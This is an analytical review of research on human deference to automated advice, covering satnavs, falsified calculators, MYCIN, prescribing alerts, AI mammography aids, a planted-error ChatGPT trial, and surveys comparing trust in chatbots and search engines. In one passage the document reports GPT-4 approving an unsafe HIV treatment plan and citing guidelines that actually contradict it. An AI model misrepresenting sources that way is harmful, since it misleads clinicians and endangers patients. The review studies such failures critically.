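People's accounts of using satnavs sound much less deferential. In the RAC survey, only 12% of users said they followed the directions without question, and 89% said they sometimes ignored them. Of those who ignored them, 84% said doing so had got them there faster, though drivers who leave the suggested route rarely find out how long it would have taken.

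The 12% in the survey and the 79.5% in the simulator could both be accurate, because someone who ignores the satnav on the way to work can still follow it into a one-way street in a strange town. *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice* (1991) reports a similar split in an early trial in Berlin, before consumer satnavs existed. Drivers had a low opinion of the routes the system recommended for regular journeys and often didn't follow them, but they thought much better of it, and used it more, in unfamiliar areas.

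The Berlin results are close to what Hugo Mercier's account of human vigilance would predict, since regular commuters can compare the advice with their own knowledge. Li and colleagues' results fit the account less well, but three trips along a simulated road teach people much less about a route than years of commuting.

### Calculators that give false answers

A calculator is easier to test than a satnav because it has no voice or map and there is no doubt about the right answer. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested 482 American undergraduates across three studies. The students thought they were trying out a tutoring program. For 362 of them, the researchers had altered the program's on-screen calculator to give false answers to certain problems.

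In the first study, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. It gave the age in 1994 of a woman born in 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 divided by 12 as 648 instead of 563.83. In the second and third studies, it added 120%, which made the woman 114. It also made errors of a different kind on two new problems. It gave a negative answer for −9 × −7, and it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is always less than 1.

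LaCour and colleagues looked for three signs of suspicion. Students could report suspicion in a comment box at the end. They could override the calculator by typing in the whole problem, seeing the false answer and submitting the right one instead. They could also recheck by typing in the problem at least twice. The first four rows of the table show the share of calculator users who overrode or rechecked on each problem. The last row shows the share of all students with the altered calculator who reported suspicion.

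| Problem | Study 1 (+15%) | Study 2 (+120%) | Study 3 (+120%, with prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 (wrong sign) | not asked | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 (3 added) | not asked | 26% | 38% |
| Reported suspicion at the end | 3% | 39% | 44% |

(These percentages follow from the paper's counts. For the first two problems in the third study, the paper itself prints 52% and 38%, which don't match the counts it gives.)

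In the first study, 79% of the students who used the calculator to work out the woman's age showed no suspicion of the false answer, and 93% showed none on the division problem. Over-reliance may have been higher, because students who typed in the problem again, got the same false answer and accepted it were counted as suspicious. The problems themselves weren't confusing, since 97.5% of the students whose calculator worked properly got the age right and 87% got the division right.

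If chatbots invite more deference than earlier tools, people must defer to them at higher rates than these, at least for small errors in sums that people don't do in their heads, and 93% leaves little room for an increase.

### What made students suspicious

Making the errors bigger raised suspicion, but less than one might expect. In pilot tests, errors of 30%, 60% and 90% raised little suspicion, so the researchers settled on 120%. Even then, the size of the error mattered mainly for the half of the students whose problems described something real, such as their grandmother's age. The other half saw the same calculations as bare arithmetic, such as "What is 1,994 minus 1,942?"

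Presenting the problem as a grandmother's age made no detectable difference in the first study, presumably because 60 is as believable an age as 52. In the other two, students who saw real-world versions were much more likely to become suspicious, because a grandmother is very unlikely to be 114. LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and found that the larger error had no significant effect on students who saw only numbers.

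In all three studies, students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to notice the false answers. But they were no less likely to use the calculator, even for problems as easy as −9 × −7.

LaCour and colleagues distinguish between deliberately checking an answer, for instance by estimating it beforehand, and noticing an error because it stands out. They cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated first. If people mostly rely on errors standing out, they are likely to miss a plausible error, however large it is. That may be why a false quotient of 648 troubled so few students.

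Offering a prize didn't help much. Students in the third study could win a $5 gift card by finishing in the top 15%. They did better on the numeracy test than students in the earlier studies, but they weren't significantly more suspicious of the calculator than those in the second. The prize was small, though, and someone checking a drug dose or a tax return has more at stake. Delaying the calculator's answers by four seconds in the first study had no detectable effect either.

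Mark LaCour gave Times Higher Education a broader explanation in *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019). He said that when a technology extends what people can do, they mistake this for "some sort of internal ability". This resembles the finding that people who have looked up explanations online overrate their own knowledge, but the calculator studies didn't test his explanation. A student who never questions the calculator may overrate her own arithmetic or think very little of it.

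### Why following usually pays

Satnavs and calculators are usually right, and following them takes little effort. It can therefore be sensible to follow them even when one's own judgement disagrees. Suppose a driver remembers the correct turn 82% of the time, roughly as Li and colleagues' participants did without guidance, and has a satnav that is right 99% of the time (an invented figure). At a junction with two possible turns, the driver and the satnav disagree only when one is right and the other wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chances are:

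satnav right, driver wrong = 0.99 × 0.18 = 17.8%

driver right, satnav wrong = 0.01 × 0.82 = 0.8%

So the satnav is right in about 96% of disagreements, and a driver who always follows it will do well. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the satnav was right only half the time. By the same calculation, it was right in just 18% of disagreements, so always following it was a bad policy. Participants without feedback had no good way to find this out, and were probably applying a habit that works with real satnavs.

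The calculation also leaves out whatever else the driver can see. A gate across the road is strong evidence that the satnav is wrong this time, however good its record, and noticing it takes almost no effort. Checking a calculator takes more work. A wrong answer looks just like a right one on the display, so to find the error in 648, a student has to do the division she was using the calculator to avoid.

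Because failures are rare, people also get little practice at spotting them. Professionals who work with automated aids have a similar problem, which researchers call automation bias. Catching one error may not reduce people's reliance on a tool much. In the study by LaCour and colleagues, students used the calculator about as often after they became suspicious of it as before. This may have been reasonable, since four of its first six answers were correct.

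## How much did professionals defer to expert systems?

A doctor using a medical program already knows a good deal about its subject, unlike a driver following a satnav in a strange town. If knowledge protects people from bad advice, as Hugo Mercier's account of vigilance suggests, professionals should catch most of a tool's mistakes. Expert systems are a good test of this because their designers built them for professionals. Some of these systems could also give reasons for their advice, which satnavs and calculators can't.

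The evidence seems to conflict. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, did at least as well as specialists in a blinded test but never entered ordinary practice, which makes doctors look unwilling to defer. Yet when researchers gave medical students and doctors a computerised aid that was deliberately wrong, many of them followed it.

### How a rule-based system reaches its advice

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections, at first of the blood and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Its knowledge took the form of if-then rules, which its developers at Stanford University drew from specialists' experience, published cases and hospital records. The conclusion of one rule could be a condition of the next. This chain is invented and much simplified, but it works in MYCIN's manner:

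- Rule 1: IF the symptoms began a week or more before admission, THEN the illness started slowly (strength 1.0).
- Rule 2: IF the patient has meningitis AND the illness started slowly, THEN tuberculosis is the cause (strength 0.6).
- Rule 3: IF the certainty of tuberculosis is above 0.2, THEN include drugs against tuberculosis.

MYCIN worked backwards from the choice of drugs to the information needed to make it. Choosing drugs required identifying the likely causes, and assessing tuberculosis as a cause required knowing how the illness started, so the program prompted the doctor to enter when the symptoms began. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, shows that the doctor typed answers to a series of questions, and it opens with instructions for correcting typing errors.

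The strengths, known as certainty factors, let the program use evidence that falls short of proof. When it applies a rule, it takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's strength. Suppose the doctor is certain that the patient has meningitis but only 0.8 certain about the date:

certainty of a slow start = 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8

certainty of tuberculosis = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

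Another rule might support tuberculosis with a certainty of 0.5, perhaps because a relative has the disease. The program then removes half of the remaining doubt:

combined certainty = 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

This is above 0.2, so the drugs go on the list.

MYCIN could explain its recommendations and answer questions about its reasoning (Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues, 1976). In the invented case, a doctor who asked why the date mattered would see the rule that needed it. If she knew that the headaches were an old migraine, she would know which step to reject. The explanation listed the rules the program had actually applied, but those rules could still be wrong, and a doctor who couldn't judge a rule would gain little from seeing it.

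A chatbot's explanation may have no such connection to how it reached its answer. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to plan the treatment of a patient with HIV and a fungal form of meningitis. The plan included starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomized trial had found that starting so early raised mortality. They then asked GPT-4, a newer model, to check the plan. It approved the plan and, when asked for references, cited World Health Organization guidelines that strongly advise against starting early. A doctor who asked GPT-4 to justify its approval would have got a second false statement, and would have noticed only by knowing the guidelines or looking them up. Current models may well get this case right.

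### Good advice that stayed in the laboratory

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten patients with meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked difficult and varied cases from a county hospital. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions judged them all, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

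The judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, the treatments the patients had received scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN clearly performed at the specialists' level, but it was not really better than the best of them, who received 50 acceptable ratings out of 80 to MYCIN's 52.

The judges didn't know a computer was involved, so they couldn't rate its advice lower or higher because of that. An earlier test of MYCIN had been hard to interpret partly because it was unblinded, so this bias could have affected the ratings.

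The judges often disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN recommended penicillin, and so did four of the eight judges. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. Such disagreement makes over-reliance hard to measure, since the judges would have split evenly on whether a doctor was right to take MYCIN's advice.

The evaluation of MYCIN tested its advice, not whether anyone would follow it. Yu and colleagues said that whether practising physicians would accept the system remained an open question. MYCIN's developers later wrote that they wanted their next system to overcome the barriers that had prevented MYCIN's clinical use, and they titled an editorial on the subject "Good Advice is Not Enough". A program can stay out of hospitals because it is awkward to use, even if doctors would trust its answers, so MYCIN's absence from hospitals doesn't prove that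 doctors refused to defer to it.

Doctors' stated attitudes weren't especially hostile, either. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, found that a significant part of the medical community expected computer consultation to benefit medical practice eventually. They cite a 1972 survey that also found supportive attitudes. A 1979 follow-up got almost identical results, but the follow-up report included a warning that physicians might be reluctant to accept computers in clinical work. These surveys measured stated trust in a technology that few respondents can have used. MYCIN's history therefore doesn't provide a rate of deference.

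### When a prescribing alert is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Research on it began in aviation. Linda Skitka and her co-authors, quoted by Schwartz and colleagues, concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. Researchers divide the resulting errors into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong warning or recommendation.

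In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both kinds by studying the alerts that pop up when a doctor orders a drug that may harm the patient. These alerts do a small part of an expert system's job by warning that a drug is unsafe for a patient with a particular condition.

The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each worked through nine invented cases in a simulated prescribing system, entering a list of medicines for each patient. Every list contained one serious mistake, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. In three cases the system gave no alerts and the students knew it. In three it correctly flagged the mistake. In the other three it missed the mistake and flagged a safe medicine instead.

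| What the student did | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the real mistake | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students a great deal. But when the system wrongly flagged a safe medicine, they left it out 64.3% of the time, which is a direct measure of over-reliance. Students rarely left these medicines out when there were no alerts, so the false alerts raised the rate by about 57 percentage points.

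Students also did worse when the alert system missed a real mistake. They caught only 22% of these mistakes, compared with 51% when they worked without alerts.

The students could easily check the alerts against a standard drug reference, which was available from the prescribing screen and linked from each alert. The researchers also told them that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and that they should always double-check, which is a clearer reminder than most real users get.

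Other features of the experiment probably raised the error rate. The students were not treating real patients, and only 7 of the 120 had training in electronic prescribing. Leaving out a medicine after a warning also feels cautious, even when the patient needs it, so people may be more willing to follow a false warning than advice to give a dangerous drug.

Lyell and colleagues found that neither complicated cases nor interruptions made a significant difference to how much students relied on the alerts. They compared cases containing six pieces of information with cases containing seventeen, and interrupted students in some of the simpler cases with a dose calculation. They had thought students might rely on the alerts more in complicated cases, where the alerts would be harder to check.

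Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing". These people would seem careful if judged only by a log of which references they opened.

Practising doctors make similar errors. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners said what they would prescribe, saw advice from a decision aid and could then change their answers. Wrong advice led a significant number of them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. This is stronger evidence of deference than a wrong final answer alone, which a doctor might have given without the advice.

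In another study that Schwartz and colleagues cite, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The acceptance rate was far below the students' 64.3%, perhaps because the clinicians were qualified and had real patients.

Clinicians may not know how closely to check a tool's output. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical program for detecting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals had already installed. The model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians hadn't recognised how poor it was, understandably, since they see alerts one patient at a time.

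### Experienced radiologists and an imaginary AI

Medical students have limited knowledge to check advice against, but Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez describes, tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The experiment therefore simulated an image classifier, not a rule-based expert system.

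The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, as Mercier would expect, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study compared bad suggestions with good ones, not with no suggestions, so some of the drop reflects the loss of useful help. Some of the mammograms may also have been difficult. The readings had no consequences for patients, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use. In principle, a high error rate gives people more chances to become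 suspicious, but these radiologists may not have known that the suggestions were wrong.

A smaller experiment by Taib and colleagues (2026), also in Sánchez's review, tested how readers perform when an AI aid fails to flag a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without the aid. For the cancers the aid missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. In the prescribing experiment, students' detection rate fell proportionally further, from 51% to 22%, when the alert system missed a mistake.

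Using an aid for a long time might also weaken the skill people need to check it. Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies done in the three months before their hospitals introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% of those done in the three months after. The study (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

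None of these experiments shows that the doctors deferred because the advice came from a machine. Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested this by giving physicians the same wrong advice and attributing it either to an AI system or to a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a readiness to take advice from any source that seems competent. Testing the claim about chatbots requires the same kind of matched comparison.

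### Doctors who got wrong advice from a language model

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran a similar randomized trial with a language model, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

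Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in its recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

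The sample is small. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, gives an enrolment of 50, so the results may leave out six people. All the physicians had taken the AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't entirely prevent undue deference.

Only three of the six cases contained a planted error, which may partly explain why the effect looks modest beside the older results. If the averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the 18.3-point difference overall implies a difference of about 37 points on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others couldn't have been misled by it, so the difference among those who consulted it would be roughly 52 points, though this figure depends on several assumptions.

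Here are the trial and the earlier experiments side by side:

| People and error | Correct without the error | Correct with the error | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students, missing alert | 50.9% | 22.2% | 28.7 |
| Medical students, false alert | 92.6% | 35.7% | 56.9 |
| Inexperienced radiologists, wrong rating | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Very experienced radiologists, wrong rating | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
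| Screening readers, unflagged cancer | 71% | 39% | 32 |
| Physicians, ChatGPT errors in half of cases | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 (18.3 adjusted) |

In the raw figures, the language model's errors did no more damage than those of the older aids, and after the rough corrections the effects fall within the same range. So these experiments provide no evidence that physicians defer to a chatbot more than clinicians deferred to alerts or image aids.

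These results also don't rule out that chatbots invite more deference than expert systems. The students given wrong alerts and the screening readers were compared with people working unaided, whereas the radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan were compared with people given correct advice. The tasks and the people also differ. The most important difference is in the errors, because an error that is easy to spot will mislead fewer people whatever tool delivers it. A fair test would give doctors the same false warning about the same drug, as a pop-up alert for one group and in a chatbot's reply for another.

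A diagnosis may still cause more trouble than an alert. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a flagged spot on a scan by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He offers this as an untested hypothesis, and the prescribing experiment counts somewhat against it, since the students could have checked a false alert in the drug reference and most still followed it.

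Showing the reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered after seeing a language model's answer, and again after seeing the chain of reasoning behind it. When the model's answer was biased, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and a physician whose answer stayed the same may have been right to ignore the model. The physicians also tended to rate biased answers as neutral or poor, so they did notice something was wrong.

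When the advice arrives also seems to matter. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw an AI recommendation before forming their own view, and a language model's explanation had a particularly strong effect on physicians when it came first. A prescribing alert appears only after a doctor has entered a drug, whereas a doctor can ask a chatbot for a diagnosis before forming her own. If professionals do defer more to chatbots, this difference in timing could partly explain why.

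## Do people say they trust chatbots more than search engines?

When researchers ask, people usually say they trust search engines as much as chatbots or slightly more, except in one small laboratory study and among people who use chatbots every day. Critics who worry about deference often assume that people trust chatbots more. The studies measure stated trust, which can differ a lot from behaviour, as it seems to among satnav users.

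### Two expectations about machine advice

Before chatbots, research on advice from computers had produced two opposing findings. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described one of them, "algorithm aversion", in 2015. In most of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Many writers now use the term more loosely, for any reluctance to take advice from a machine.

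In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then saw some advice and could revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved:

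weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 70 kg, sees advice of 80 kg and settles on 76 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.6. This weight is a closer measure of deference than a trust rating, because it records what people did with the advice. Ordinary participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did.

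Both findings can be true, since Dietvorst's participants had seen the machine fail and Logg's hadn't. Perhaps people defer to a chatbot readily at first and too little once they have caught it in an obvious mistake. But both teams compared a machine with a person, and a search engine is also a machine, although people wrote most of the pages it links to. So we can't firmly predict from either finding whether people defer more to chatbots than to search engines.

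### The same text under two labels

The best-controlled evidence on stated trust comes from Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). In January 2024, they collected nine answers from what Google now calls AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Five answers dealt with policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four with other public concerns, such as how often adults need vaccines. That spring, 4,927 Americans rated the answers. The sample roughly matched the adult population, though only 9% were 65 or over, compared with 22% of adults.

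The comparison between AI and search uses two of the experiment's six groups. One group (814 people) saw the answers as AI summaries and was told that generative AI had written them. The other (842 people) saw the same words laid out as a Google featured snippet and was told that generative AI had not written them. Neither group saw links.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

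The paper's main result was that people trust AI search less than traditional search. The difference was 0.043 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one rating in 23 moving by one point. It may also be due to chance. When Li and Aral randomly shuffled the group assignments 500 times, differences at least that large appeared about 27% of the time. Their main analysis made the result look more certain, probably because it treated the 44,343 ratings as independent even though each person gave nine.

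The label had a clearer effect on sharing. People were less willing to share the AI-labelled answers, by 0.141 points, and this result held up in the shuffling test. That doesn't necessarily mean they believed those answers less, since some people may be happy to use an AI answer themselves but embarrassed to send one to a friend.

Two of Google's nine answers contained mistakes, which Li and Aral noticed but left in. The answer about fighting inflation included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. The vaccine answer gave too narrow an age range for a booster. Both groups saw the same errors, which is necessary for a fair test of deference. The AI label significantly lowered trust only on inflation, and it lowered willingness to share on vaccines. Perhaps the label made people read more critically and notice that something was wrong. With nine topics,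 the pattern could also be a coincidence, and the researchers didn't set out to test for it.

Participants trusted the AI-labelled answers more if they had a college degree, had worked in technology or often used AI. Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did. Educated and technically experienced people may know more about AI's mistakes and still feel comfortable with it.

### What a label effect leaves out

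Li and Aral came close to isolating how telling people that a text came from AI changes their trust in it. The wording was identical with and without the AI label, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result, though the layout also changed slightly, from an AI summary to a snippet. If people trusted chatbots mainly because they believe AI is especially clever or objective, the label should have raised trust, but it didn't.

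But both groups saw a single answer in a box rather than a ranked list of links, so the experiment can't show whether people trust one composed answer more than ten competing pages. Participants also didn't hold a conversation, ask follow-up questions or choose the topic. The experiment couldn't detect the effects of these features, which critics blame for deference, because it didn't vary them. People could distrust the word "AI" a little and still accept nearly everything a fluent chatbot tells them.

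A label also reminds people that AI wrote the answer. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for a year knows that AI writes its answers, but may rarely think about it.

The experiment provides only weak evidence about behaviour. Li and Aral found that people who gave higher trust ratings clicked more and spent less time on each page, which they took as a sign of less critical reading. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on the page, and trust explained only 0.1% of the variation in time. The clicks are hard to interpret because the researchers counted every click on the page, including any on the rating questions, and most of the AI groups had no links to click. People who saw the search label spent about 2.5 seconds less on each page than those who saw the AI label, the opposite of what one would expect if AI answers made people read less critically.

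### Links, highlights and other people's opinions

The other four groups saw AI-labelled answers with something added. The table shows how each change affected the ratings. Some rows compare separate groups, and others compare two versions that the same people saw on different topics.

| Change to the AI-labelled answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links added | +0.091 | +0.121 |
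| One invalid link instead of all valid links | −0.021 (within chance) | −0.008 (within chance) |
| Coloured highlighting added | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Only doubtful claims highlighted, instead of both kinds | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Few users found it helpful, instead of most | −0.213 | −0.286 |
| Explanation of how AI search works added | −0.011 (within chance) | +0.011 (within chance) |

The experiment's best-known result is that adding links raised trust, and it made no detectable difference whether they all worked. In five of the seven altered answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken one, and in the other two they replaced one with a link to a page unrelated to the claim. Participants could have discovered this by clicking the link, but those who had links made only about one more click every three pages than those who didn't, which is too few to catch one bad link among several.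 They seem to have treated links as a sign of quality without following them.

Trusting a claim with a broken link is a failure to check, but not quite over-reliance, because the claim may still be true. The effect was small. Links raised trust more among people without a degree and people outside technology, who had trusted AI answers less to begin with.

Highlighting had a larger effect. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange marked statements for which it had found conflicting content or none. Participants who saw highlighting saw either orange alone or a mixture of green and orange, and trust fell more with orange alone. If the two versions were shown about equally often, the figures imply that the mixture left trust almost unchanged, although Li and Aral report that both versions reduced it. Nobody saw green alone, so the experiment can't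 support the paper's broader claim that highlighting lowers trust even when it signals high confidence.

Some of that loss of trust was probably sensible, because the researchers marked in orange only claims that conflicted with other evidence online. But people rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether they became more doubtful about the orange claims in particular.

The researchers also told some participants what percentage of users had found the AI's information helpful. They had drawn these percentages at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others. Trust was 0.213 points lower with the low percentages, about five times the difference between the AI and search labels. The information shown with an AI answer evidently affects people's ratings far more than whether they think AI wrote it.

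### Ratings of the real tools

Other researchers have asked people to rate the actual ChatGPT and Google. These ratings can reflect the format and conversation that Li and Aral left out, but also differences in the answers. Someone who trusts ChatGPT more because it gave her a better answer isn't trusting it too much.

The clearest result in ChatGPT's favour comes from Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Search*. They had 21 people, mostly young and mostly women, look up answers to health questions with both ChatGPT and Google. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated their trust in ChatGPT's information at 4.05 on average, and in Google's at 3.77. They also trusted ChatGPT more as a tool, by 3.58 to 3.31. In interviews, several complained about commercial material in Google's results, and one said that ChatGPT's well-organised answers made it feel more reliable. Another had checked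 the identifiers ChatGPT gave him for scientific papers and found that every one was wrong.

Although these participants trusted ChatGPT more, they were no keener to use it. They rated their intention to use it for health questions at 3.52, compared with 3.57 for Google.

A larger survey found no difference in trust. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, by Mendel, Singh and colleagues, reports a February 2024 survey of 281 Americans who had used both kinds of tool for health questions. They found chatbots less useful than search engines, but also less biased and less inclined to serve advertisers. Mendel and colleagues suggest that these opinions cancel out. People may trust a source because it seems competent or because it seems to be on their side, so chatbots' apparent lack of bias could make up for their being less useful. If so, advertising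 in chatbots could lower trust in them even if their accuracy didn't change.

*A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025) reports a survey experiment at the Norwegian School of Economics that also split trust into parts. People rated Google as more functional and more reliable than ChatGPT, but equally helpful. They rated ChatGPT as more helpful than Wikipedia and about as reliable. The three tools didn't differ significantly on ability, benevolence or integrity, the qualities researchers traditionally use to describe trust between people.

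Some participants also read a warning that ChatGPT may provide incorrect information, which had no measurable effect on their trust. Telling drivers about a navigation aid's reliability had similarly little effect. The orange highlights in Li and Aral's experiment did lower trust, perhaps because they pointed to particular statements. Most people already know that chatbots can be wrong, so they learn little from a general warning.

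Interviews suggest what people consider when they give these ratings. Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people for *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?* Not all of them trusted ChatGPT as much as the older sources. Their trust in a source depended mainly on whether they thought someone was vetting its information and whether the information seemed complete. A chatbot's answer can easily seem complete, but it's much harder to see who, if anyone, has vetted it.

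### Users trust what they use

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 Americans who had used both ChatGPT and Google. Of these, 113 used both every day, and 60 used Google every day but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. The two groups gave very different answers. The last two rows are average ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Use both daily | Use only Google daily |
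|---|---|---|
| Trust ChatGPT more than Google | 58% | 17% |
| Trust Google more than ChatGPT | 42% | 83% |
| "I find ChatGPT to be trustworthy" | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| "I find Google to be trustworthy" | 4.17 | 4.00 |

People who trust ChatGPT have more reason to use it every day. This self-selection can produce a large gap in trust between users and non-users even if using the tool changes nobody's mind. People who catch a chatbot in a bad mistake may also stop using it, leaving the more satisfied or more forgiving among its daily users. So the figures don't refute Dietvorst's finding that seeing errors lowers trust, because a survey of current users misses many of the people who quit because of errors.

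Self-selection also makes the overall result depend on who takes part. In this survey, the percentages imply that about 76 of the 173 people, or 44%, trusted ChatGPT more. If only a fifth of the sample had used both tools daily, and each group had answered in the same way, the overall figure would have been:

0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × 17% = 25%

A survey could therefore find that people prefer Google by three to one, or that most prefer ChatGPT, depending only on who takes it.

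Daily users of both tools were also more willing to put up with errors. They averaged 3.54 out of 5 when asked whether they would prefer ChatGPT for its ease of use even if it sometimes gave incorrect or misleading information, compared with 2.38 for the other group. The higher score could reflect deference, but Yazan and colleagues point out that people who use both tools may be checking ChatGPT's answers on Google. Someone who always does this can accept a less accurate chatbot without deferring to it.

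The same pattern appears when people compare chatbots with each other. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who had heard of Anthropic's chatbot Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. That gap is 35 points, while ChatGPT's was 24. Zou, who works at the company Profound, interprets Claude's gap as trust earned through use. That may be part of the explanation, but people who already trusted Claude were presumably more likely to try it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign people to a chatbot at random and follow their trust over several months.

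### What the population surveys add

Most of these studies recruited people who were already online and fairly comfortable with technology. Larger surveys include many people who don't use chatbots. A Pew survey of 5,119 American adults found that 49% use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* draws on online surveys of nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets, conducted in January and February (Tobitt, 2026, *Publishing trends for 2026*). Only 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news in general (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*). Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who used chatbots for news and 17% among those who didn't. Only 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, so the overall figure mostly reflects the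 opinions of people with little experience of them.

The report also covers behaviour: 4% of people said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% for search engines. These figures aren't strong evidence that people check chatbots less, because The Decoder reports them as shares of all respondents, and far more people use search engines than get news from chatbots. If most of the 4% came from the 10% who use chatbots for news weekly, then a fairly large minority of those users often click through. A fair comparison would need the rate among each tool's users. Even then, clicking a search result isn't necessarily a check, because it's the normal way to read the answer.

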